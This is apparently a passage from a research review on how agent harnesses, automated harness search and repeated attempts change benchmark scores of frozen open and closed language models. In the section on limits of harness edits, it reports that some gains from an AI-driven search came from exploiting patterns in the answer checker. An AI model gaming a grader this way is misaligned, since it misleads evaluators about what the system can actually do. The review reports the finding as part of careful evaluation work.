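Much of the work on Qwen Code had little to do with fixing bugs in Python projects. The largest change in the study added a machine-readable format for the program's input and output, and another translated the interface into other languages. Such features make a harness more useful to people without raising its benchmark score. Releases with a larger share of new-feature code tended to have higher resolve rates (rank correlation 0.438), but none of the 22 development measures significantly predicted whether the score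 would rise or fall from one release to the next. The flat trend is good evidence that ordinary development doesn't automatically make a frozen model more capable, but much weaker evidence about what developers could achieve if they tried to raise the score.

### Epoch AI's upgrade

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced the harness it uses for SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the old harness used tools from SWE-agent 1.0.1, which some models often failed to call correctly. Each such failure counted as a failed task. The open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in this setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless harness.

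The new harness is a simple loop with a bash shell and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's apply_patch format. Epoch AI chose these formats because other developers often adopt them, so a model is more likely to have been trained on at least one. After every turn, the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left.

Epoch AI reports that scores rose "significantly" when it re-evaluated key models, but its changelog gives no before-and-after scores for open models. It also changed the test environments and token limits in the same update, so the rise can't be attributed to the harness alone. The new limits are 2 million tokens of ordinary input and output and 20 million of cached input, and models rarely reach them unless stuck in a loop. If the old limits were tight enough to end useful runs, part of the rise came from allowing more computing. Given the failed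 tool calls that Brand and Denain described, the new tools probably helped some models too, but the published information doesn't show how much.

The 24.6-point gap for DeepSeek R1-0528 roughly indicates how badly the old harness may have suited an open model. It doesn't measure the upgrade's effect, because Agentless works quite differently from Epoch AI's new harness.

Retests of open models face a further problem when the evaluator doesn't host the model. Epoch AI reports in its newsletter that it tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, through different hosting companies. Every model's scores differed between companies. Some hosts cut off long responses or returned empty ones. With gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach one host, so low, medium and high effort produced the same results. The companies were noticeably worse at serving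 new models than established ones, and they tend to fix such faults over time.

An open model's score could therefore rise between a test at release and another a year later because the host had repaired its software, even if the weights and harness were identical. Anyone repeating the Qwen Code study over a longer period would need to keep the model on one server of their own, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did.

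### Open models from 2024

Most published agent scores for open models from 2024 come from papers about training. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to work in OpenHands. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also describes fine-tuning this model for OpenHands, and *SWE-smith* (2025) describes fine-tuning it for SWE-agent. *Seed-Coder* (2025) includes a score for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B in Agentless, without further training.

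Agentless leads the model through a fixed sequence of steps, from finding the faulty code to writing a patch, whereas OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model decide what to do next. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified. The two approximate figures are the final scores in *SWE-Dev* minus the gains it reports.

| Model | Further training | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | OpenHands | about 1.8% | *SWE-Dev*, June 2025 |
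| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | none | OpenHands | about 6.6% | *SWE-Dev*, June 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | none | Agentless | 19.4% | *Seed-Coder*, June 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 runs | OpenHands | 20.6% | Pan and colleagues, December 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | yes | OpenHands | 36.6% | *SWE-Dev*, June 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 runs | SWE-agent | 40.2% | *SWE-smith*, April 2025 |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | Agentless | 41.0% | *SWE-smith*, April 2025 |

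Without training, the 14-billion-parameter model in Agentless scored about three times as high as the 32-billion-parameter model in OpenHands. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but *Seed-Coder* also reports higher scores with Agentless than with OpenHands in most of its tests. Seed-Coder-8B, a small open model from 2025, scored 19.2% in Agentless and 11.2% in OpenHands. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, which probably helps a weak model because it can't stray from the task or skip editing a file. Agentless also usually generates several patches and selects one, so the extra attempts may account for part of its advantage.

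Closed models from the same period fit this explanation fairly well. *SWE-smith* lists GPT-4o at 38.8% in Agentless and 23.0% in SWE-agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, scored slightly higher in OpenHands (53.0%) than in Agentless (50.8%), but only 33.6% in SWE-agent. These figures come from a public leaderboard, and the entries may not all use the same version of each model or harness. Brand and Denain, for example, give GPT-4o's Agentless score as 33.2%.

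Training raised these models' scores more than any harness change measured on them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from about 6.6% to 36.6% in the same harness. But training on only 491 example runs raised it to 20.6%, and so few examples probably taught the model little about programming. They may mostly have taught it how to work in OpenHands. If so, a harness that suited the model better might have produced some of the same gain without training. The smaller model's 19.4% in Agentless also suggests this.

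Nobody appears to have published a controlled retest of an open model from 2024 in a 2026 harness. The February 2026 update of the bash-only leaderboard doesn't provide one, because it covered what Willison describes as the current generation of models. The closest substitute is a table in *InCoder-32B* (2026), a paper about a newer coding model. It lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 5.0% on Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 4.5% on version 2.0, and leaves its SWE-bench Verified score blank. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a later model of similar size, scored 23.8% on both versions of Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, also an open model from 2024, scored 5.0% on version 1.0 and 0.0% on version 2.0.

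Those low scores suggest that two years of progress in agents had not made the 2024 models good at command-line work. Without scores for the same tasks in an older harness, though, they don't show whether the models gained anything. A proper retest would be straightforward because the weights, the SWE-bench tasks and the old versions of open-source harnesses are still available. It would run Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the 2024 versions of OpenHands and Agentless and in several current harnesses, with the same server, time limit and number of attempts.

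## Harnesses improved by automated search

Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code barely changed a frozen model's score, but most of that work had other aims. In automated search, the only goal is a higher score. A coding model reads the logs of failed runs, rewrites the harness, tests the new versions and keeps the best, while the model that solves the tasks stays the same. Such searches often add 10 points or more on the tasks they use. On new tasks, the gains range from zero on average for strong closed models to 15 to 20 points for two open models with low starting scores.

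### The search loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a simple version of the search:

1. The researchers choose a model to keep fixed, a set of search tasks and a few existing harnesses. They run these harnesses and save the code, scores and full logs in a folder.
2. A coding agent called the proposer (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) looks through the folder, works out why runs failed and writes one or more new harnesses.
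3. Each new harness that passes a basic check runs on the search tasks with the fixed model.
4. The results go into the folder, and the loop returns to step 2. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.
5. The researchers pick a harness by its score on the search tasks and test it on tasks the proposer has never seen.

In a text-classification experiment, the median new harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the proposer could read the full logs, compared with 34.6% when it had only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%.

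The search is meant to maximise J(M,H) for a fixed model M, but it can only estimate J from scores on the search tasks. If 60 equally good harnesses each ran once on 89 tasks, and outcomes changed between reruns as often as on Liu and Han's hard tasks (13%), the best would beat the average by about 6 points through luck alone. Step 5 corrects for this, but several studies omit it.

### Ten rounds on Terminal-Bench

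Lee and colleagues published the proposer's notes from a search on Terminal-Bench 2. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-tuned harness that scored 64.4% in the search's own tests.

In round 1, the proposer guessed that stray markers in the terminal output were confusing the model. It removed them, but it also added instructions to clean up files, and the score fell to 58.9%. Round 2 changed how the harness confirms that a task is finished, kept the new instructions and scored 57.8%. The proposer then noticed that both versions shared these instructions and concluded that they made the agent delete things it still needed. Round 3 removed them and scored 63.3%. Three more edits also lowered the score.

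The best version in the search came in round 7, when the proposer left the existing code alone and added a single shell command that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. Agents usually take two to four turns to find this out themselves.

The score differences that the proposer tried to explain may be noise, although its reasoning sounds sensible. All four scores are consistent with a test of 90 attempts, each worth 1.1 points. If so, the round 3 harness failed only one more attempt than the original, while the round 1 harness failed five more and the round 2 harness six more.

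On the full benchmark, replacing Terminus-KIRA with the final harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.7% to 76.4% and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.7% to 37.6%. Both models are closed, and the search used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split. The Meta-Harness entry in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which came second to last, had the same problem.

### Results for open-weight models

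Other projects add safeguards to the loop. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the coding model must predict which tasks each edit will fix, and edits that don't work are undone. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejects an edit if it makes the agent fail a task it had already solved. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an edit must not lower the score on either of two sets of tasks. Automated search for better agents is older than these projects. *HarnessX* cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches over a growing database of agent variants, and HyperAgents, which can also change the search procedure itself.

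The table shows results for open-weight models. The last column shows whether the final test used tasks excluded from the search.

| Model | Method | Benchmark | Before | After | Separate test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta-Harness | Text classification, 3 datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | Meta-Harness | 200 olympiad-level maths problems | 47.6% | 50.6% | yes |
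| GLM-5 | Self-Harness | AppWorld | 44.4% | 85.0% | partly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Agentic Harness Engineering | Terminal-Bench 2, 89 tasks | 51.7% | 61.8% | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HarnessX | ALFWorld, 134 simulated household tasks | 53.0% | 97.0% | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HarnessX | GAIA, 103 research questions | 20.3% | 37.4% | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HarnessX | WebShop, 100 shopping tasks | 36.0% | 49.0% | no |
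| Qwen3.5-9B | HarnessX | SWE-bench Verified, 55 tasks | 23.6% | 41.8% | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HarnessX | τ³-Bench, customer service | 93.5% | 94.6% | no |

The two results with separate test tasks are the most reliable, but neither comes from an agent that uses tools over a long run. The harnesses only choose which worked examples to put in the prompt. The 7.7-point gain for gpt-oss-120b is measured against the best hand-designed method. Most of it came from one dataset about criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On nine further datasets, the new harness scored 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-designed method. In the maths test, an ordinary keyword search for similar solved problems scored 48.9%, and the harness found by automated search scored only 1.7 points higher.

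*Self-Harness* reports higher scores for three open models on each of three benchmarks, in both sets of tasks. The second set was used to choose which edits to keep, so it isn't an independent test. But selection alone could hardly explain GLM-5's 40.6-point gain. A gain that large may mean the original harness was a poor fit for the model.

Lin, Liu and colleagues ran their search with the closed model GPT-5.4, starting from a harness with only a bash shell. Ten rounds of search, which took about 32 hours, raised GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Without further changes, the finished harness also raised the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 5.1. Someone with an open model can therefore benefit from a search that another group ran with a different model.

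These transfer tests ran new models on the same tasks the search had used, and the harness contains 12 written lessons from those tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, GPT-5.4 solved two more tasks with the harness, raising its score from 75.2% to 75.6%, and used 12% fewer tokens. GPT-5.4 already had a high score, so a weaker model might have gained more, but Lin, Liu and colleagues did not test one.

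They also added parts of the new harness to the original, one at a time. The lessons alone raised the Terminal-Bench score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3 and the code that runs between steps by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The coding model was much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. About a third of the fixes it predicted happened, roughly five times the rate expected by chance, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke.

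### Where harness edits stop helping

The scores in *HarnessX* are optimistic because a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, and the final score comes from the best of up to 15 rounds. Qwen3.5-9B mostly kept its gains on GAIA and WebShop, scoring 36.4% and 46.0% in the last round. On SWE-bench Verified, the main results show an 18.2-point gain, but the paper describes the improvement as noise, with no durable gain.

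The predictions of how many tasks each edit would fix help explain the difference. *HarnessX* defines an edit's hit rate as the number of tasks it fixed divided by the number it was predicted to fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the most productive kinds of edit had hit rates of 0.39 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while every kind had a hit rate of about 0.05 for Qwen3.5-9B. Across all three models, 62% of failures were incomplete fixes, in which the agent found the right part of the code but repaired only some of the places that needed it. A harness can prompt a model to look for the remaining places, but a model with 9 billion parameters often can't write the missing code.

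Edits worked very well for the same small model on ALFWorld, where hit rates reached 0.84 for new processing steps and 0.71 for changed settings. One of those steps finds tool calls that the model wrote in its reasoning text and sends them properly. This resembles the gpt-oss case, in which the model chose the right action but the harness couldn't use its output. Despite the low hit rate on SWE-bench, small models can therefore benefit from a better harness when the failure is mechanical.

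Harness edits alone seemed to reach a limit for Qwen3.5-9B on two other benchmarks too, with scores levelling off at about 37% on GAIA and 49% on WebShop. Training the model on the same runs raised its best scores by another 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A better search might have raised the scores further without training.

A search can also make a harness worse. GPT-5.4's score on GAIA fell from 73.8% to 49.5% because edits that helped with some questions hurt others. The system reached 87.4% when it kept several harnesses and chose among them by the type of question. However, it chose using past results on the same 103 questions, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

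Some gains come from exploiting the grader. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search found that the agent's web tool returned empty pages from Wikipedia and wrote a new one that fetches the text directly. The score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the newly correct answers were genuine, but according to the logs, some passed by exploiting patterns in the answer checker.

### Search compared with simple retries

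A harness search takes a lot of computing power, which could instead be used to attempt each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and gave each method a budget of five attempts per task. They searched with the Agentic Harness Engineering method, but turned off the component that collects ideas from outside sources because it could import harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.

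| Method | Average score, no access to tests | Average score, with access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, one chosen | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Search for one shared harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The 82.0% for retries is effectively a pass@5 score, because the benchmark's own tests determined which of the five attempts counted. Users don't normally have such tests. The middle column is closer to ordinary use, because the model had to choose among its own attempts. Retries still scored 4.9 points higher than the shared harness in that column.

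Retries use extra tokens on every future task, though, whereas a search uses them only once. *HarnessX* estimates that its GAIA search used about 108 million tokens and that the new harness would save that many over about 1,300 tasks. On ALFWorld, however, the new harness used about 60% more tokens per task. Comparing a search with retries at equal budgets on 89 tasks therefore fairly tests whether the search does better on those tasks, but it undervalues a harness that thousands of people will use.

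That argument only holds if the harness helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. If outcomes vary between reruns as much as they did in Liu and Han's study, the standard error of the average change is about 2.5 points, so the test could have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points, but a gain of 10 points is very unlikely.

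Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that the models can solve. They found much larger effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles in which the agent has to discover the rules. Its score runs from 0 to 100, counts only completed levels and is lower if the agent needs more moves than people do. When agents could rewrite their harness while playing, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote small tools, such as one that compares successive screens. These gains don't show that the resulting harness would help with another game, because the agents improved it with constant feedback from the game they were playing.

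### Two revisions on ARC-AGI-3

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether harness improvements made on one set of games carry over to others. Each model built a harness for itself, played five games, and revised the harness twice after reading the logs. The researchers then ran every version on 20 other games. They ran the whole process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for a total of 27 searches.

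The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games and by 2.80 points on the other games, where the 95% interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35. That interval includes both zero and gains that users would notice. Scores on the other games rose in 15 searches and fell in 12. The gain was 5.62 points larger on the practice games than on the others, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77, which excludes zero.

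Part of the problem was that the models always replaced the old version, even when the new one was worse. Choosing whichever version did best on the practice games raised the gain on new games to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), but the researchers thought of this rule after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test. The models also made only two revisions, compared with 10 to 20 rounds in other studies, though longer searches have had mixed results. Lehmann and Vahdati cite one project whose gains carried over after 20 to 40 rounds, and another that accepted 39 of 40 updates while its test score fell by 14.5 points.

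Better harnesses can raise scores a lot on this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses that people helped to design. The automated searches scored well below 100 on average, although a few came close.

### New models writing harnesses for old ones

A frozen open model's scores could keep rising if each new generation of coding models wrote a better harness for it. In the text-classification experiment in *Meta-Harness*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the harness for gpt-oss-120b, which had come out about six months earlier. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. But they used the same model to write all the harnesses, so their results can't show whether a stronger model would write better ones.

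*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) separately varied the model that writes the harness and the model that uses it. Seven models wrote harnesses, from the small open-weight Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points, and no writer was best on all three. Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use written procedures. In one example, it and Opus 4.6 wrote instructions with the same sequence of steps.

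The model that used the harness mattered much more. The table gives each model's score before the edits and after edits by the best of three writers. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
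| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

These gains are more trustworthy than most because the researchers scored each task before the writer saw any logs from it. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points and gpt-oss-120b gained 15.8, which is good evidence that automatic edits can help an open model on new tasks from the same benchmark. But gpt-oss-120b started at about its bash-only leaderboard score and ended 20.4 points below OpenAI's published score, so the edits recovered less than half of the points it had lost in an unsuitable harness.

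Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that mid-range models benefit most, because strong models have less left to gain and weak ones often fail to use what the writer gives them. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a set of instructions in only 25% of its runs and followed them in 14% of those. Opus 4.6 opened them in 96% and followed them in 76% of those. But the pattern isn't consistent across benchmarks. On SkillsBench itself, Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6 and more than Qwen3-235B.

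The small differences between writers may partly reflect the design of the study. On two of the three benchmarks, the writers could change only the written instructions, while a stronger model's advantage might lie in creating new tools or rewriting the control loop. The averages also include Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as users, which gained little regardless of the writer. Still, Qwen3-235B did not need a stronger model's help on SWE-bench Verified. Its average as a writer there is so high that it must have gained about 19 points from its own instructions, roughly as much as any of the three writers gave it.

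In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a GLM model with expert guidance solved 98% of a long series of grid puzzles and saved its programs and notes in the harness. A weaker Qwen model then failed to use them on held-out puzzles. Without training, Qwen solved 18 of 100 puzzles in the full harness, compared with 31 in a simple loop. After training, it solved 47 to 52. A harness written by a stronger model can evidently be too complicated for a weaker one, unless the writer tests it with the weaker model and simplifies it, as the search in *Meta-Harness* would.

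For now, the evidence that newer models can write useful harnesses for older open ones is fairly good, but the evidence that each generation writes better ones than the last is weak. A direct test would have coding models from several generations rewrite the whole harness of one old open model, with the same budget and a separate set of test tasks. *HarnessX* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the harnesses in all its main experiments and lists open-weight writers as untested. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses repeated attempts to compare harnesses before and after a Meta-Harness search, but it examines what kind of gain the search produces, not which model should run it.

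## Repeated attempts: more reliable success or more solvable tasks

A new harness can raise a frozen model's score by making it succeed more often on tasks it already solves occasionally, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before. For open models, the difference affects how well anyone can predict later gains. If a model solves a task once in twenty attempts on release day, an evaluator who repeats the task often enough will notice, and can expect a better harness to make that success routine. Newly solvable tasks are harder to foresee. In the most direct study so far, most of the gain on fixed questions came from more reliable success. New tasks became solvable mainly where the agent could look for information or act on its surroundings.

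### From pass@1 to pass@k

Coverage, another name for pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ each time, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. Nobody knows the true pᵢ, so researchers run n attempts on each of N tasks, count the successes cᵢ and estimate

pass@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

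where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. When k equals n, the estimate is simply the share of tasks with at least one success.

Suppose each harness gets four attempts at each of two tasks, A and B. The base harness solves each task once. The new harness solves task A in all four attempts and never solves task B.

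| Harness | Task A | Task B | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| New | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the base harness, C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3/6, which gives a pass@2 of 50%. On a leaderboard based on single attempts, the new harness would be 25 points ahead. But someone who can run four attempts and tell which one worked should keep the base harness, because it can solve both tasks.

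In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues call more frequent success "elicitation" and wider coverage "expansion". They used the Meta-Harness search to optimise harnesses for several open-weight models. On each benchmark, they compared the model in its base harness, the model in the optimised harness, and a stronger reference in the base harness. The reference was either a larger model from the same family or the same model at higher reasoning effort.

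### Text classification

In three of the benchmarks, the model labels a fixed text. It predicts a diagnosis in Symptom2Disease, criminal charges in LawBench and the starting materials of a chemical reaction in USPTO. The base harness puts labelled examples into the prompt. The optimised harness builds a memory from the same examples and retrieves the relevant parts for each case.

| Benchmark | Measure | gpt-oss-20b, base | gpt-oss-20b, optimised | gpt-oss-120b, base |
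|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | pass@64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | pass@64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

On LawBench, the optimised harness adds 25.14 points to gpt-oss-20b's score with a single attempt but only 3.00 points with 64 attempts. The model's 16.05-point lead over gpt-oss-120b also disappears with more attempts, and gpt-oss-120b is ahead from 11 attempts onwards. With the base harness, gpt-oss-20b solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimised harness it solved 56, of which 49 were the same cases and 7 were new. The 49 shared cases account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points, so about five sixths of the single-attempt gain comes from solving the same cases more reliably.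 The net gain of three cases could easily be chance.

gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern when Kim and colleagues optimised a harness for it. Its LawBench pass@1 rose from 27.95% to 38.66%, while its pass@64 went from 60% to 59%.

Coverage at 64 attempts means little when there are few possible answers. Symptom2Disease has 22 diagnoses, so random guessing would find the right one within 64 attempts about 95% of the time, as often as either harness did. LawBench and USPTO don't have this problem because their answers are open-ended. But the researchers set the temperature to 0 on all three benchmarks, so attempts differed largely because the base harness drew new examples each time and the optimised one rebuilt its memory. When the optimised harness reused one memory for all 64 attempts, its LawBench coverage fell from 56% to 53%, the same as the base harness's. Some of the measured coverage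 may come from variety in the prompts.

At 64 attempts, the optimised harness had lower coverage than the base harness on three datasets that the search had not used. The gap was 6.00 points on FiNER (financial terms), 8.00 on GoEmotions and 11.33 on Banking77 (customer requests to a bank). The losses already appear at four attempts, when random guesses would rarely succeed on Banking77, so guessing can't explain them. On FiNER and GoEmotions, the optimised harness was slightly ahead at pass@1 but no longer ahead at two attempts.

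The code explains the loss on Banking77. If a dataset has at least 30 labels and they are short, the optimised harness uses a prompt that allows several labels per answer. This suits LawBench, where a defendant can face several charges, but Banking77 accepts exactly one label. For a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave both "order_physical_card" and "country_support", and only the second was correct. A rule that helps on one dataset can therefore make correct answers less likely on another. Such losses are not inevitable, since Lee and colleagues found a small average gain when they moved a Meta-Harness result to nine new datasets.

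### Tasks where the agent can look for information

On HotpotQA, an agent answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. One question requires information about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The base harness runs two searches, but here the second just restated the question. It never found the article on Litto in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the text didn't mention the producer. The optimised harness used the name it had found in the first search as its second query. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

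Both harnesses had the same limits of four model calls and two searches, so the improvement came from a better query. Raising the limits generally didn't help much. When Kim and colleagues allowed 12 calls and 12 searches and optimised new harnesses, average coverage at 128 attempts was 87.2%, compared with 87.8% under the tighter limits. With its own optimised harness, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 89.0% of the HotpotQA questions at least once, compared with 85.3% for gpt-oss-120b in the base harness.

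Results on the hard subsets are less encouraging. In AppWorld, the second benchmark of this kind, agents write Python code to operate simulated apps. The ranges below come from two optimisation runs.

| Hard tasks, pass@128 | Base harness | Optimised harness | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 70.73% | 70.73–73.17% | 78.05% (Qwen3-32B) |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b at medium effort | 82.54% | 88.89–92.06% | 92.06% (high effort) |

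These percentages are consistent with subsets of 41 HotpotQA questions and 63 AppWorld tasks. If those sizes are right, the model solved at most one more hard HotpotQA question with the optimised harness, and between four and six more hard AppWorld tasks. The AppWorld result is the better evidence that the harness made more tasks solvable. But the same weights solved as many hard AppWorld tasks in the old harness at high reasoning effort, so the optimised harness did no better there than a change of settings.

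A better search doesn't seem to fix the shortfall on HotpotQA. One run produced 40 candidate harnesses for Qwen3-8B, and all of them scored below Qwen3-32B on hard questions at every number of attempts. The researchers then repeated the search with more hard questions. Pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost level with Qwen3-32B's 59.51%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.17%. Some of the 40 candidates had higher coverage on hard questions than the one the search selected. Choosing harnesses by their single-attempt score can therefore discard versions that would solve more tasks over many attempts.

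Strict grading could have made these gains look larger than they were. HotpotQA's usual exact-match rule marks "Marcy Playground was formed first" wrong when the reference answer is "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B, and a harness could gain many points just by making the model answer briefly. Kim and colleagues used a more lenient grader for their comparisons. They also repeated the search to maximize scores from that grader, and again found that the gains shrank with more attempts.

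A similar contrast appears when a model is trained instead of given a different harness. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) note that reinforcement learning on static maths problems mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve, since the trained and untrained models have similar coverage after many attempts. For agents that use tools, they found that the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. Fine-tuning on the same data reduced coverage, so access to tools isn't enough by itself. Still, the parallel supports the idea that coverage grows when training or a harness helps an agent gather information it would otherwise miss.

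### Repeated attempts with open coding models

Retrying is the simplest way to raise an unchanged model's score. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite, using a harness called Moatless Tools. The model solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two closed models, solved 43%. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% at a total cost of $10.80, while a single attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% and cost $39.

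With 250 attempts, a wrong patch can pass unreliable tests by luck. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had such tests, but removing those issues gave similar results. A more important limitation is that they used the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempt, as with the retries on Terminal-Bench.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without them by running two open-weight models in mini-swe-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, eight times per task.

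| Model | Random attempt | Attempt chosen by the best method | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 67.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.5% | 71.4% | 78.6% |

In the best method, the model writes a weighted list of criteria for each task, scores several unfinished runs against it and continues the most promising. This closed about half the gap between choosing a run at random and choosing perfectly. However, the model judged the runs using advice that GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, had written based on graded runs from other tasks in the benchmark. A fixed list of criteria did no better than a random choice for Nemotron 3 Ultra and did 2.5 points worse for Qwen3.6-27B.

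An open model can also choose among its own attempts without help from another model. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), several copies of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super attempt each task separately. The same model then compares the attempts in pairs, checking whether each followed the instructions, produced the right output and left any errors. Choosing among five attempts raised its score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. On three versions of SWE-bench, choosing among three attempts added only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

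A harness could do all this automatically and submit one answer, so its pass@1 would include the benefit of the retries. The user would benefit, but the harness would use several times as much computing per task.

### Recognising a correct answer

Coverage is only useful to someone who can pick out the correct attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how much an imperfect checker limits the result. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p, and a checker accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. If the harness submits a random accepted answer, the chance that it is correct after N attempts is

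S(N) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p)

As N grows, S(N) approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, and its checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then a = 0.09 and s = 0.18, so the chance of submitting a correct answer never exceeds 50%. After 50 attempts, the agent has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the checker has accepted about as many wrong answers as correct ones. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the limit would be 91%.

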